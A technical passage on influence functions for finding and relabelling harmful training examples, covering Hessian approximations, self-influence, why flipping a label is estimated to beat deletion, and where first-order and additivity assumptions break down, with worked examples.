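A model with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, which would take up about four terabytes, and inverting it would take far longer than training. Koh and Liang never construct it. The vector v and the matrix H are the same for every training example, so they first solve the linear system

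Hs = v

for s, once. The influence of each training example is then −s·g, a single dot product.

Solving for s requires only the product of H with a vector, which takes about as much computation as a gradient. A simple way to approximate this product, used by Tan and colleagues, is to compute the gradient at θ̂ and again after a tiny step along the vector, then subtract the first from the second and divide by the step size.

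Conjugate gradients, a standard method for large linear systems, finds s by minimising ½ s·Hs − v·s. An exact answer can take as many steps as the model has parameters, but a good approximation usually takes far fewer. Each step requires a pass through the whole training set. Kong and colleagues used this method for logistic regression.

For neural networks they used stochastic estimation, which is cheaper per step. It relies on a matrix version of the series 1/a = 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …. Starting from s = v, the program repeatedly replaces s with

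v + s − H̃s

where H̃ is the Hessian on one randomly chosen example or a small batch. The loss has to be scaled down first, or the series may diverge. On a dataset of 55,000 handwritten digits, Koh and Liang averaged ten runs of 5,000 steps each. The result was accurate even though the program had drawn fewer examples than the dataset contains. On larger networks the method can need thousands of steps, and Wang and colleagues found that its accuracy depended heavily on the step size.

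Regularisation makes the linear system solvable. A penalty on the squared size of the parameters adds a constant λ to each diagonal entry of the Hessian. News20, a text dataset that Kong and colleagues used, has 1.36 million features but fewer than 20,000 examples. Without the penalty, its training loss would be completely flat in most directions, and the Hessian would have no inverse.

In a neural network the Hessian can also have negative curvature, because training has stopped short of a minimum. Researchers then add λ only in the influence calculation, which is called damping, and often replace the Hessian with an approximation that never has negative curvature. Damping shrinks the inverse most in low-curvature directions. With λ = 0.01, the inverse falls from 1 to 0.99 where the curvature is 1, but from 1,000 to 91 where it is 0.001. Wang and colleagues showed that stopping the stochastic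 method early has much the same effect, and that influence estimates get noticeably worse without these low-curvature directions.

### What it costs

Kong and colleagues reported how long their program took to identify the harmful examples, on a server with one Nvidia 2080 Ti graphics card.

| Dataset | Examples in dataset | Model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes records | 768 | Logistic regression | 0.03 seconds |
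| News20 | 19,954 | Logistic regression | 1.8 seconds |
| Criteo advertising clicks, 1% sample | 456,674 | Logistic regression | 7.1 seconds |
| Avazu advertising clicks | 14.6 million | Logistic regression | 4.2 minutes |
| MNIST digits | 70,000 | Small neural network | 4 to 5 hours |
| CIFAR-10 images | 60,000 | Neural network with 8 layers | 7 to 9 hours |

These figures date from 2022, and the hours for the networks may partly reflect the implementation. Kong and colleagues say that scoring one training example takes on the order of n times as many operations as the model has parameters, where n is the number of training examples. But by Koh and Liang's analysis, scoring all the examples takes roughly the same amount of computation.

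Much of the later progress has been in handling the Hessian. EK-FAC treats each layer of a network separately and approximates its curvature with two much smaller matrices. It factorises these once per model and can reuse the result for any number of reference sets. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) mentions that influence functions have been used on language models with 50 billion parameters. Researchers can now run EK-FAC with a public software package, Kronfluence, as in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026).

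EK-FAC's simplifications introduce errors that more computing time cannot remove. Wang and colleagues therefore used EK-FAC to speed up the stochastic method, which then usually converged in fewer than 200 steps. Other researchers avoid the linear system. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* replaces the inverse Hessian with a covariance estimated from many parameter settings sampled near the trained ones, and works with billions of parameters. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) does the heavy computation in advance, so that each new query needs only forward passes through the model.

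Tan and colleagues used EK-FAC to score 12 million image-caption pairs in 4.1 hours. That is 200 times as many examples as in CIFAR-10, in about half the time, but the comparison favours the newer method because they used much faster hardware and only the last layer of the image model.

The program must still compute a gradient for every training example. *LoRIF* identifies storing or recomputing these gradients as a separate bottleneck when people query a large dataset repeatedly. Relabelling with one fixed reference set needs only one linear solve and one pass through the gradients, so a faster solve matters more here than more efficient repeat queries.

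### Influence on the reference set and self-influence

Many papers on label errors use a different score, self-influence, which measures an example's effect on its own loss. Replacing v with g in the deletion formula gives

(1/n) g·H⁻¹g

Self-influence is the estimated rise in an example's own loss if the model were retrained without it. Estimating it requires no clean data. A high value means the model fits the example mainly because it trained on that example, with little support from the others. Mislabelled examples often have high self-influence, but so do correctly labelled examples of rare cases.

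Self-influence is never negative when the Hessian is positive definite, so it can't distinguish harmful examples from helpful ones. In the ten-example model, self-influence is 0.15 for each example labelled 0 and 0.067 for each labelled 1. Someone who checked the highest scores first would start with the 0s, although the 1s are the harmful examples. Flipping a 0 to a 1 would raise test risk from 0.714 to 0.780.

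However, self-influence may be the better score for finding wrong labels. Tan and colleagues changed 20% of the labels in several image datasets and looked at the 20% of examples with the most suspicious scores. On CIFAR-100 (100 classes), self-influence found 91% of the changed labels and influence on the reference set found 84%. On ImageNet (1,000 classes), the figures were 54% and 47%. Zhu and Cangelosi ranked MNIST digits with their original labels by self-influence and judged 16 of the top 20 to be mislabelled or ambiguous. Neither test measured whether flipping the labels would lower test risk.

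The use of influence functions for label cleaning goes back to a spam experiment in Koh and Liang's 2017 paper. They took 4,147 training emails from the Enron1 dataset, flipped a random 10% of the labels, and trained a logistic regression on the words in each email. They then simulated a person who checked the emails in order of self-influence and corrected any flipped labels, and compared this with checking in order of training loss and in random order. Over 40 repeats with different flips, checking by self-influence found the flipped labels with the fewest checks, and test accuracy recovered soonest.

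Self-influence has an advantage over training loss because it takes account of the input. In logistic regression it equals (1 − p)² x·H⁻¹x/n, whereas the loss depends only on p, the probability the model gives to the example's label. If the model fits two emails equally badly, self-influence ranks the one with the more unusual combination of words higher.

The ranking only determined which emails the person read first, and the person supplied the correct label. If a correctly labelled email came near the top, the person read it unnecessarily but left its label unchanged.

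## Why does the estimate favour flipping a harmful label over deleting the example?

An automatic method has no person to supply the correct label, so it must either delete a harmful example or flip its label. For cross-entropy, the influence estimate always favours flipping. Deleting the example removes its pull on the parameters. Flipping its label also adds a pull in the opposite direction, so the parameters move further the same way. How much further depends only on p, the probability the model gives to the observed label.

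### The gradient identity

An example's loss is −ln p with its observed label and −ln(1 − p) with the flipped label. By the chain rule, the two gradients are

g_old = −∇p / p

g_new = ∇p / (1 − p)

Both are multiples of ∇p, so one is a multiple of the other:

g_new = −(p/(1 − p)) g_old

The estimated effect of relabelling depends on g_old − g_new, which is now

g_old − g_new = g_old (1 + p/(1 − p)) = g_old/(1 − p)

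Since the estimated effect of deleting depends on g_old in the same way,

change from flipping ≈ (change from deleting)/(1 − p)

The extra change from flipping is p/(1 − p) times the change from deleting, so if deleting an example would lower the reference loss, flipping its label would lower it more. In the earlier model with ten examples, p was 0.6 for the examples labelled 1, so the estimate for flipping one was 1/0.4 = 2.5 times the estimate for deleting it.

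The reference gradient v and the inverse Hessian appear in both estimates, so they do not affect the ratio. The identity is exact for deep networks as well as for logistic regression, although the influence estimates themselves are less reliable for deep networks. It requires keeping any penalty on large parameters separate from the individual losses. Koh and Liang include the penalty in each example's loss, so deleting an example also deletes a share of the penalty, which changes the ratio slightly.

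There is another way to see why the identity holds. Suppose someone drew a new label for the example at random, choosing the observed label with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p. The output that minimises the expected cross-entropy is then p, which is what the model already gives. The expected gradient must therefore be zero:

p g_old + (1 − p) g_new = 0

Rearranging this gives the identity again. The argument relies only on the fact that predicting the true probability minimises the expected cross-entropy. Statisticians call losses with this property proper, and the identity therefore holds for every smooth proper loss. For example, squared error on the probability is (1 − p)² with the observed label and p² with the flipped one, and the gradients, −2(1 − p)∇p and 2p∇p, have the same ratio as before.

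### The two published theorems

Kong and colleagues presented the result at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2022, as Theorem 1 of their paper. It says that flipping the labels of all the harmful examples gives a lower test risk than removing or down-weighting them. The guaranteed difference is at least

(σ/n) × (the sum of their influences)

where σ is the smallest value that either q/(1 − q) or (1 − q)/q takes on the training examples, and q is the model's predicted probability of label 1. The proof substitutes the identity for each example and adds up the results.

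The bound is much looser than the identity. Of the two ratios, only the one equal to p/(1 − p) matters for any one example. If p is 0.9, the extra gain from flipping is nine times the gain from removal, but σ is at most 1/9. A single training example with an output of 0.999 brings σ down to 0.001. The theorem therefore establishes which option is better on this estimate, but gives little information about the size of the difference.

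Kumar and Hemachandra (2025) prove a matching result as Theorem 3 of *DeGLIF for Label Noise Robust Node Classification using GNNs*, which Transactions on Machine Learning Research accepted in August 2026. Their training examples are nodes in a graph, such as scientific papers linked by citations, and a graph neural network classifies each node using information from its neighbours. The proof treats labels 1 and 0 separately and reaches the same factors, 1/(1 − p) for flipping and p/(1 − p) for the extra gain over deletion.

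In a graph, deleting a node also deletes its links, which changes what the network computes for its neighbours. Kumar and Hemachandra include this effect in the influence formula they use to find harmful nodes, but leave it out of their proof of Theorem 3. They prove only that flipping a harmful label beats dropping that label from the training loss while the node and its links stay in place. If a node is harmful mainly because of its links, deleting the whole node could still be better than flipping its label.

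Theorem 3 covers nodes selected by their total influence on the reference set. It doesn't extend to the paper's voting rule, which flags a node if removing it would lower the loss on a large enough share of the reference examples. Suppose removing a node would lower the loss by 0.001 on each of 30 reference examples and raise it by 0.01 on each of the other 20. The rule flags the node because removing it would lower the loss on 60% of the examples, but the total loss would rise by 0.17. By the identity, flipping the node's label would raise the loss even more.

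Both theorems compare first-order estimates, not the losses of retrained models. Kumar and Hemachandra state theirs as an exact inequality, but the proof relies on the influence approximation. Both theorems also assume that influences are additive when they sum over many examples. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) explains that a first-order estimate should be accurate when one example is removed from a large training set, because the change is small, but that removing a fixed fraction of the data is a large change.

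### A worked example with 100 labels

Suppose a training set contains the same input 100 times, with 70 labels of 1 and 30 of 0. The true probability of label 1 is 0.6. A model trained on these labels outputs 0.7, and its test cross-entropy is

−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.6956

The lowest possible value is 0.6730, at an output of 0.6. The training set has too many 1s, so each of them is harmful.

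To calculate the estimates, let the single parameter be the log-odds of the output. The reference gradient is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, and the Hessian is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. An example labelled 1 has a gradient of 0.7 − 1 = −0.3. With the label flipped, the gradient is 0.7, which is −0.7/0.3 times the old one, as the identity requires. The estimated change from deleting a 1 is

(1/100) × 0.1 × (−0.3)/0.21 = −0.00143

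Dividing by 1 − p = 0.3 gives −0.00476 for flipping it.

| Change to one of the 1s | New output | Test cross-entropy | Estimated change | Exact change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.700 | 0.6956 | | |
| Delete it | 69/99 = 0.697 | 0.6942 | −0.00143 | −0.00142 |
| Flip it to 0 | 69/100 = 0.690 | 0.6911 | −0.00476 | −0.00448 |

Flipping is better than deleting here by a factor of 3.2, close to the predicted 3.3. Both lower the number of 1s, but deleting a 1 also lowers the total number of labels, so the share of 1s hardly changes. Flipping keeps the total at 100, so the share falls more. The estimate is less accurate for the flip because the flip moves the model further.

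The factor applies to harm as well as gain. Deleting one of the 0s would raise the test cross-entropy by an estimated 0.0033. For a 0, p is 0.3, so flipping it to 1 would raise the cross-entropy by 0.0033/0.7 = 0.0048. If errors in the reference set make a helpful example look harmful, flipping its label would therefore raise the test cross-entropy more than deleting it.

### Correct labels and well-fitted examples

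This calculation doesn't depend on whether a label is wrong. Even if all 70 labels of 1 were correct and exceeded the expected 60 only by chance, flipping one would still lower test risk. Kong and colleagues offer two explanations for why relabelling helps. If the label was wrong, relabelling corrects it. If not, the example was probably biased, and changing it may make the model more robust. The theorem doesn't rely on either explanation and requires only that the influence be positive.

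The size of the advantage depends on how well the model fits the observed label.

| p | Gain from flipping ÷ gain from deleting | Extra gain ÷ gain from deleting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 |

When p is 0.01, the model already strongly predicts the other label, and flipping is barely better than deleting the example. Labels with such a low p are often the most obvious errors. Flipping has the largest advantage over deletion for labels that the model has fitted closely. Some of these are wrong labels that a flexible model has memorised, but in a reasonably clean dataset most labels that a good model fits are correct.

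Kong and colleagues point out that the extra gain rises rapidly with p, and conclude that flipping well-fitted harmful examples brings a large improvement. This holds only if the influence stays the same as p rises, and usually it doesn't. Let s be the log-odds that the model gives to the observed label. Then

g_old = −(1 − p)∇s

g_new = p∇s

and the difference between them is −∇s, whatever the value of p. In logistic regression, ∇s depends only on the input and the label. Two examples with the same input direction and label, one fitted well and one badly, therefore have flips of equal estimated value per unit of input size. Deleting the well-fitted one achieves less, because a well-fitted example pulls only weakly on the model. The ratio of 100 at p = 0.99 mostly reflects how little deletion would do. For a given ∇s, the extra gain is proportional to p, so it doubles between p = 0.5 and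 p = 1 instead of growing without limit.

Kong and colleagues flip an example's label if its influence exceeds a threshold, but influence measures the benefit of removing weight, not of flipping. With a threshold of 0.002, they would flip an example with an influence of 0.0027 and p = 0.1, for which the estimated benefit of flipping is 0.0027/0.9 = 0.003. They would not flip an example with an influence of 0.0015 and p = 0.95, although the estimated benefit is 0.0015/0.05 = 0.03, ten times as large. Ranking examples by the estimated effect of flipping would be more consistent with the theorem. But it would also select more labels that the model fits well, which are more likely to be correct, so the threshold on influence may provide some protection against unnecessary flips.

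*Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* gives some evidence on both points. The identity also applies to changes in a single prediction, because v can be the gradient of a predicted probability instead of a loss. Using logistic regression, the paper ranks the training examples by their estimated effect on one prediction, then adds up the effects, largest first, until the total is enough to reverse the prediction. It does this once with relabelling and once with removal. The table gives the average number of examples needed with no added noise.

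| Dataset | Training examples | Removals needed | Flips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan defaults | 21,120 | 440 | 67 |
| Movie reviews | 6,920 | 637 | 139 |
| Hate speech | 9,632 | 412 | 49 |

Removal needed about five to eight times as many examples as flipping. This is plausible because the identity gives a factor of five at p = 0.8, although the two rankings also pick different examples. The counts are estimates, and retraining did not always confirm them. Retraining with the selected labels flipped changed the prediction in 80% of the loan cases, 72% of the movie-review cases and 87% of the hate-speech cases.

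In a second test, the experimenters first flipped 30% of the training labels and then looked for examples that would reverse a misclassification. On the loan data, an average of 45.6 of the 72.6 examples selected for removal had flipped labels, or 63%. For relabelling, the average was 11.6 of 34.5, or 34%, hardly more than the 30% expected from random selection. The gap was smaller on the movie reviews, at 46% for removal and 38% for relabelling. On hate speech, relabelling had a slightly higher share than removal, 87% against 83%. The loan and movie results fit the identity, because the factor 1 − p moves poorly fitted labels, which are often wrong, up the removal ranking but is missing from the ranking for flips. The paper stresses that relabelling selected fewer correctly labelled examples in total, which is true on all three datasets, but flipping those examples would give them wrong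 labels.

The linear estimate also puts no limit on how far the parameters should move. In logistic regression, down-weighting an example, deleting it and flipping its label all move the parameters in the same direction, by increasing amounts. Adding a second copy with the flipped label would move them further still, so the estimate would favour that over a single flip. It favours flipping over deletion because flipping moves the parameters further in a direction that appears to lower test risk at their current values.

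### How far the result depends on the loss

Many classifiers produce a score instead of a probability and predict the class from the score's sign. With labels coded as −1 and +1, the margin m is the score times the observed label. It is positive when the model agrees with the label. Flipping the label changes m to −m. A margin loss ℓ(m) depends on the example only through m. Cross-entropy is the margin loss ln(1 + e^(−m)) if the score is the log-odds of the output.

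The gradient with the observed label is ℓ′(m)∇m, where ℓ′ is the slope of the loss. With the flipped label it is −ℓ′(−m)∇m. Subtracting the second from the first and dividing by the first gives

(change from flipping)/(change from deleting) = 1 + ℓ′(−m)/ℓ′(m)

If the slope is negative everywhere, the ratio is above 1. The estimate therefore favours flipping over deletion for any strictly decreasing margin loss, as it does for cross-entropy, although the size of the advantage differs. Only the training loss affects this ratio, because the reference loss enters through v, which cancels. The table shows the ratio for four losses at different margins.

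| Training loss | m = −3 | m = 0 | m = 0.5 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, ln(1 + e^(−m)) | 1.05 | 2 | 2.65 | 8.39 |
| Unhinged, 1 − m | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Hinge, max(0, 1 − m) | 1 | 2 | 2 | Deleting has no effect |
| Squared, (1 − m)² | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | −2 |

The unhinged loss is the simplest case. van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) proposed it in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* because symmetric noise doesn't change which classifier minimises it, up to scale. Its slope is −1 everywhere, so the estimated effect of flipping is always exactly twice that of deleting. With a linear model and a penalty on large parameters, the best parameters are proportional to the average of the inputs, each multiplied by its label. Das and colleagues analysed the same kind of averaging classifier. Deleting an example removes its term from the sum, and flipping its label also adds the negative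 of that term, so flipping changes the parameters exactly twice as much as long as the weights of the other examples stay fixed.

With hinge loss, which support vector machines use, flipping a harmful example is estimated to help at least as much as deleting it, but not always more. The loss has a slope of −1 below a margin of 1 and zero above it. If the example's original margin m is below −1, the flipped example has a margin above 1 and therefore zero gradient, so flipping and deleting have the same estimated effect. If m is between −1 and 1, flipping has twice the estimated effect of deleting. If m is above 1, the example has zero influence and so can't count as harmful, although flipping it would still change the model.

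The influence estimate is also poor for hinge loss, because the slope changes abruptly at a margin of 1 and the second derivative is zero on both sides. On handwritten 1s and 7s, Koh and Liang found that the estimate greatly overstated the effect of removing an example. When they calculated influence using a smooth curve of nearly the same shape, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.95. The smooth curve is strictly decreasing, so the estimate again strictly favours flipping, though only slightly at some margins.

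Squared loss reverses the ordering at large margins, because its ratio, 2/(1 − m), is above 1 only when m is between −1 and 1. van Rooyen and colleagues note that this loss is convex but falls outside the usual class of convex, non-increasing margin losses. Squared loss penalises any distance from a target score, even when the predicted score is on the correct side.

Suppose a linear classifier fitted by least squares gives a score of −3 to an example labelled +1. The label pulls the score up towards 1. Flipping the label changes the target to −1, which still pulls the score up, but half as strongly. If the upward pull was harmful, deleting the example removes all of it, while flipping removes only half. If the score is 2 instead, the original label pulls it down towards 1. When this downward pull is harmful, deleting the example helps, but flipping its label triples the pull and raises test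 risk by twice the amount that deletion would have saved. Flipping every harmful label could therefore make the model worse even when all the influence estimates are accurate.

The squared loss on a probability doesn't have this problem, since a probability can't go beyond 1. With squared loss on a score, as with cross-entropy, a flip has the same estimated effect at every margin. Patrini, Nielsen and colleagues (2016), in *Loss factorization, weakly supervised learning and label noise robustness*, call a loss linear-odd if ℓ(m) − ℓ(−m) is a multiple of m. The difference is −m for logistic loss and −4m for squared loss, so both are linear-odd, but hinge loss isn't. Flipping a label adds m to the training loss under logistic loss and 4m under squared loss, and the slope of this added term doesn't depend on the current prediction. For these two losses, all the variation in the ratio therefore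 comes from the effect of deletion.

### More than two classes

With three or more classes, there is no single opposite label. Kong and colleagues keep the binary algebra by looking for a new label that changes the loss from −ln p to −ln(1 − p). Their label is a list of weights, one for each class. If there are K classes and the model gives class k a probability p_k, the observed class gets a weight of zero and every other class gets

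t_k = ln(1 − p)/((K − 1) ln p_k)

The cross-entropy with these weights is the sum of −t_k ln p_k over the other classes. Each term equals −ln(1 − p)/(K − 1), so they add up to −ln(1 − p). With two classes, the only weight is 1, which is an ordinary flip. With more than two, the weights usually don't add up to 1. For example, if the model gives the observed class a probability of 0.5 and the other two classes probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, the weights are 0.38 and 0.15.

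Kong and colleagues then apply the binary argument to prove that this relabelling also beats removal, but the proof has a gap. It uses the gradient of −ln(1 − p), whereas the method calculates the weights once and keeps them fixed during retraining. The loss with fixed weights equals −ln(1 − p) at the current parameters but generally has a different gradient. In the example, the gradient with respect to the three class scores is (0.5, −0.4, −0.1) for −ln(1 − p) and (0.26, −0.17, −0.10) for the loss with fixed weights. These aren't multiples of each other, so the sign of the extra gain is no longer certain. The problem doesn't arise with two classes, because the weight is then always 1.

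In a variant for deep networks, Kong and colleagues avoid the weights and replace −ln p with −ln(1 − p) in the loss of each suspect example. This gives the gradient required for the proof and lowers the probability of the observed class without specifying which other class should become more likely. But the variant finds suspect examples by their training loss, so the theorem's condition of positive influence may not hold.

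Kumar and Hemachandra wanted each example to keep a single label. They put all the weight on one new class k, and the weight that turns the loss into −ln(1 − p) is then

ln(1 − p)/ln p_k

This is always between 0 and 1, and it is largest for the most probable of the other classes. In the example it is 0.76 for the class with probability 0.4 and 0.30 for the class with probability 0.1. They therefore choose the most probable of the other classes and raise its weight to 1 to keep an ordinary label. Their proof has the same gap as the one by Kong and colleagues, and raising the weight is a further departure from the theorem.

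The rule also has to pick the true class. With two classes, flipping a wrong label always does this. Kumar and Hemachandra tested a citation network of 2,708 papers in seven classes, with symmetric noise. Among the mislabelled papers that their method correctly flagged, the next most probable class was the true one for 79% at 10% noise and 58% at 50% noise, compared with about 14% for random guessing.

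## When does the estimate fail?

The comparison between flipping a label and deleting its example holds for one example and a small change. In practice, Kong and colleagues flip every label above an influence threshold at once. Their theorem and Kumar and Hemachandra's cover this only by assuming additivity, that each example affects test risk independently of the others. Without additivity, flipping a set of harmful labels can raise test risk even if flipping any one of them alone would lower it.

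### Flipping every harmful label

In the earlier training set, the same input appears 100 times with 70 labels of 1 and 30 of 0, and the true probability of a 1 is 0.6. Every 1 is harmful, and flipping any one of them is estimated to lower test cross-entropy by 0.00476. A rule that flips all harmful labels therefore flips all 70. The retrained model gives label 1 a probability of zero, so its test cross-entropy is infinite, because 60% of new examples are 1s. The 70 estimates add up to a fall of 0.33, to about 0.36, although no model can get below 0.6730.

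| 1s changed | Output after flipping | Test cross-entropy | Output after deleting | Test cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.6956 | 0.700 | 0.6956 |
| 10 | 0.600 | 0.6730 | 0.667 | 0.6827 |
| 15 | 0.550 | 0.6781 | 0.647 | 0.6778 |
| 20 | 0.500 | 0.6931 | 0.625 | 0.6743 |
| 25 | 0.450 | 0.7182 | 0.600 | 0.6730 |
| 40 | 0.300 | 0.8651 | 0.500 | 0.6931 |
| 70 | 0 | Infinite | 0 | Infinite |

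Test risk is lowest after ten flips. Twenty flips undo nearly all of the gain, and more than 20 make the model worse than it was at the start. Deletion reaches the same minimum after removing 25 examples, a quarter of the data, and it takes more than 40 deletions to make the model worse than it was at the start. From 15 changes onwards, deleting examples labelled 1 gives a lower test risk than flipping the same number. This contradicts the theorem by Kong and colleagues, whose bound implies that flipping all 70 gives a test risk at least 0.043 lower than deleting all 70, when in fact both give an infinite test risk.

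Most of the error here comes from the last step of the estimate, which extrapolates the fall in reference loss at its initial rate. The earlier steps estimate the parameters quite well. For ten flips, the formula lowers the log-odds of the output from 0.85 to 0.37, and the true new value is 0.41. But the rate at which the loss falls is proportional to the gap between the output and 0.6, so it halves after five flips and reaches zero after ten. After that, the remaining 1s are helpful and the 0s are harmful, a reversal that influence scores from the original model can't reflect.

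A safeguard that takes little compute is to calculate the reference loss at the estimated parameters, instead of multiplying the movement by the initial gradient. For ten flips this gives 0.6732, which is almost exactly right. For all 70 it gives 1.57. That is far from infinite, but it is more than twice the starting loss, which is enough warning not to flip them all.

### The threshold experiment

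Kong and colleagues varied their threshold on a real dataset, using logistic regression to tell two handwritten digits apart. They randomly flipped between 0% and 80% of the 11,684 training labels before looking for harmful ones. Each cell gives the test loss and the number of labels the method then flipped.

| Random noise | No relabelling | Threshold 0.01 | Threshold 0.002 | Threshold 0.0002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
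| None | 0.0245 | 0.0235 (6) | 0.0207 (71) | 0.0903 (530) |
| 20% | 0.2567 | 0.0443 (1,439) | 0.0315 (1,721) | 0.0392 (1,804) |
| 50% | 0.6942 | 0.0903 (3,626) | 0.0519 (4,139) | 0.0410 (4,193) |
| 80% | 1.5975 | 0.1009 (6,140) | 0.0465 (6,545) | 0.0405 (6,589) |

With clean labels, flipping 71 of them helps, but flipping 530 nearly quadruples the test loss. With 80% noise, the lowest threshold gives the best result. The 100-label example suggests that the right number of flips depends on how far the model is from the best one, which the number of examples with positive influence doesn't measure. A model trained on clean digits has little room to improve. With 80% noise, most of the labels are wrong, about 9,350 in all, and even the lowest threshold flips far fewer than that.

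The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of flipping, however. In the main text, Kong and colleagues keep every example they don't relabel, but the algorithm in their appendix drops any example whose influence lies between zero and the threshold. Raising the threshold in that algorithm therefore replaces some flips with deletions.

The test losses suggest that something like this may have happened. At 80% noise, 6,589 flips leave at least 2,700 wrong labels, or about 24% of the training set. If those labels had stayed in and behaved like random noise, the test loss should have been around 0.27, but it was 0.04. Either most of them were no longer in the training set or they barely affected the model.

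### Estimates for groups of examples

*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* reports the largest test of additivity, though for removing training examples rather than relabelling them. The experiments used logistic regression on five datasets, with 1,700 groups per dataset, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. Many groups were deliberately difficult, such as clusters of similar examples or examples that all had a large influence on one test point. The rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was still between 0.89 and 0.99, so the estimates put the groups in nearly the right order.

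The sizes of the effects were much less accurate. The estimates were usually too small, except for groups whose removal was expected to lower the test loss. These are the groups that matter for relabelling, so the estimate isn't a safe lower bound on the gain. The loss on a test point can rise without limit but can't fall below zero, so a linear estimate tends to overstate the improvement. According to the paper, the estimates also tend to be too large when examples are added, and a flip both removes an example and adds one.

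Part of the error in estimating the effect of removal arises because deleting examples reduces the curvature of the training loss, which the influence estimate ignores. A Newton step accounts for this change by using the Hessian of the remaining data. In the 100-label example, the influence estimate for deleting 25 of the 1s moves the log-odds by −0.36, the Newton step by −0.48, and retraining by −0.44. The Newton step was also close to the true effect on most of the real datasets, but it needs a new inverse Hessian for each group. Influence isn't guaranteed to rank groups correctly either. The paper includes synthetic examples of groups for which influence and the Newton step have opposite signs.

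Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, derived a correction that takes account of interactions within the group. If f is the fraction of the training set in the group, H the Hessian of the whole set and H_group the average Hessian of the group's examples, the correction is

f/(1 − f) × (I − H⁻¹H_group) × the first-order change in the parameters

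where I is the identity matrix. The correction is small for small groups, and for groups whose curvature resembles that of the whole dataset. When Basu and colleagues removed half of the training data from a logistic regression on handwritten digits, it improved the correlation with the true effects by more than 55%. Neither version gave good estimates for deep networks.

Correcting the Hessian for flipped labels doesn't improve the estimate in logistic regression. An example's contribution to the Hessian is p(1 − p) times a matrix that depends only on its input, and neither factor depends on the label. Flipping labels therefore doesn't change the Hessian at the current parameters, so the Newton step is identical to the influence estimate. The remaining error comes from the curvature of the reference loss and from changes in the Hessian as the parameters move.

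### Why tests on random groups are not enough

Kumar and Hemachandra tested additivity on a graph network. For each of several group sizes, they drew 100 random groups of nodes, added up the estimated effects of removing each node, and retrained from scratch without the group. The correlation between the estimated and actual changes in loss was 0.83 for single nodes, 0.77 for pairs and 0.76 for groups of 200. They conclude that additivity is reliable enough for practical use.

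This is good evidence about random groups, but the method removes or relabels groups it has selected as harmful. In a random group, the effects of harmful and helpful examples largely cancel, so the model hardly moves and a linear estimate works well. In a selected group, every example shifts the model in a direction that appears to reduce the loss, and these shifts add up. Correlation also ignores scale, so it would be the same if every estimate were ten times too large.

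In the 100-label example, deleting 40 labels at random typically moves the output by about 0.04 in either direction, and the loss is close to a straight line over that range. Deleting 40 of the 1s moves the output by 0.2. The estimate then predicts that test cross-entropy will fall by 0.057, but it actually falls by 0.002. A near-perfect correlation between predicted and actual changes on the random groups would not have revealed this error.

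Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, prove separate results for random and worst-case groups. They study logistic regression with d Gaussian features and n examples, of which k are removed, where k and d are both much smaller than √n. If k is larger than d, the distance between the influence estimate and the Newton step is, ignoring logarithmic factors, of order

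k^(3/2) d^(1/2)/n² for a random group

k²/n² for the worst group

The worst-case gap is larger than the typical one by a factor of √(k/d), where k is the number of examples removed and d is the number of features. Removing 100 times as many examples as there are features therefore makes the worst-case gap about ten times the typical one. A group selected by influence may not be the worst possible, but it is chosen to move the model in one direction, so it is a poor match for a random group.

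*Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) criticises the practice of scoring examples one at a time and taking those with the highest scores. It treats the hidden assumption that scores add up as a more serious problem than errors in the individual scores. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) supports this with an experiment that used influence to choose 500 to 5,000 training images for a small neural network. After retraining, the chosen images gave a higher test loss than randomly chosen ones. The selection had left out whole classes because the scores didn't account for how similar the selected images were to one another. The experiment chose examples to keep, but a list of labels to flip can be redundant in the same way.

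### When a single flip is a large change

The estimate can also fail for a single label, especially one that the model fits confidently. Suppose a training example has a feature that no other example shares. Only the penalty on large parameters then limits how confidently the model fits the label. Deleting the example returns the parameter for that feature to zero. Flipping its label moves the parameter to the same distance on the other side of zero, which is exactly twice as far as deletion moves it, whatever the value of p.

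The table compares this with the influence estimates. The numbers are changes in the log-odds that the model gives to the original label.

| p | Deleting, estimate | Deleting, true | Flipping, estimate | Flipping, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.33 | −0.41 | −0.82 | −0.81 |
| 0.9 | −0.74 | −2.20 | −7.38 | −4.39 |
| 0.99 | −0.83 | −4.60 | −82.8 | −9.19 |
| 0.999 | −0.87 | −6.91 | −874 | −13.8 |

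The estimate for flipping a label is excellent when the predicted probability p is 0.6, but it is nine times too large at 0.99 and grows without limit as p approaches 1. A confident prediction lies on a nearly flat part of the cross-entropy curve, so solving the linear system gives a very large parameter change. But the curve becomes steeper and more curved as soon as p falls, so the parameters move much less than estimated.

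The estimate for deletion is instead too small, by a factor of more than five at p = 0.99, because the example itself supplies most of the curvature that appears to hold the parameter in place. The two errors turn a true ratio of 2 between the effects of flipping and deletion into an estimated ratio of 100. For isolated examples like this one, most of flipping's estimated advantage at high p comes from these errors.

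In Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, there is a simple correction for the deletion error. It divides the influence estimate by 1 − h, where h is the example's leverage. For logistic regression,

h = p(1 − p) x·H⁻¹x/n

Leverage, h, measures how much of the curvature in the relevant direction comes from the example itself. In the row for p = 0.99, h is 0.82, and correcting for leverage changes the deletion estimate from −0.83 to −4.60, the exact answer. The flipping estimate stays at −82.8 because a flip doesn't change the Hessian. The estimated ratio of flipping to deletion falls from 100 to (1 − h)/(1 − p), or 18, which is still far above 2.

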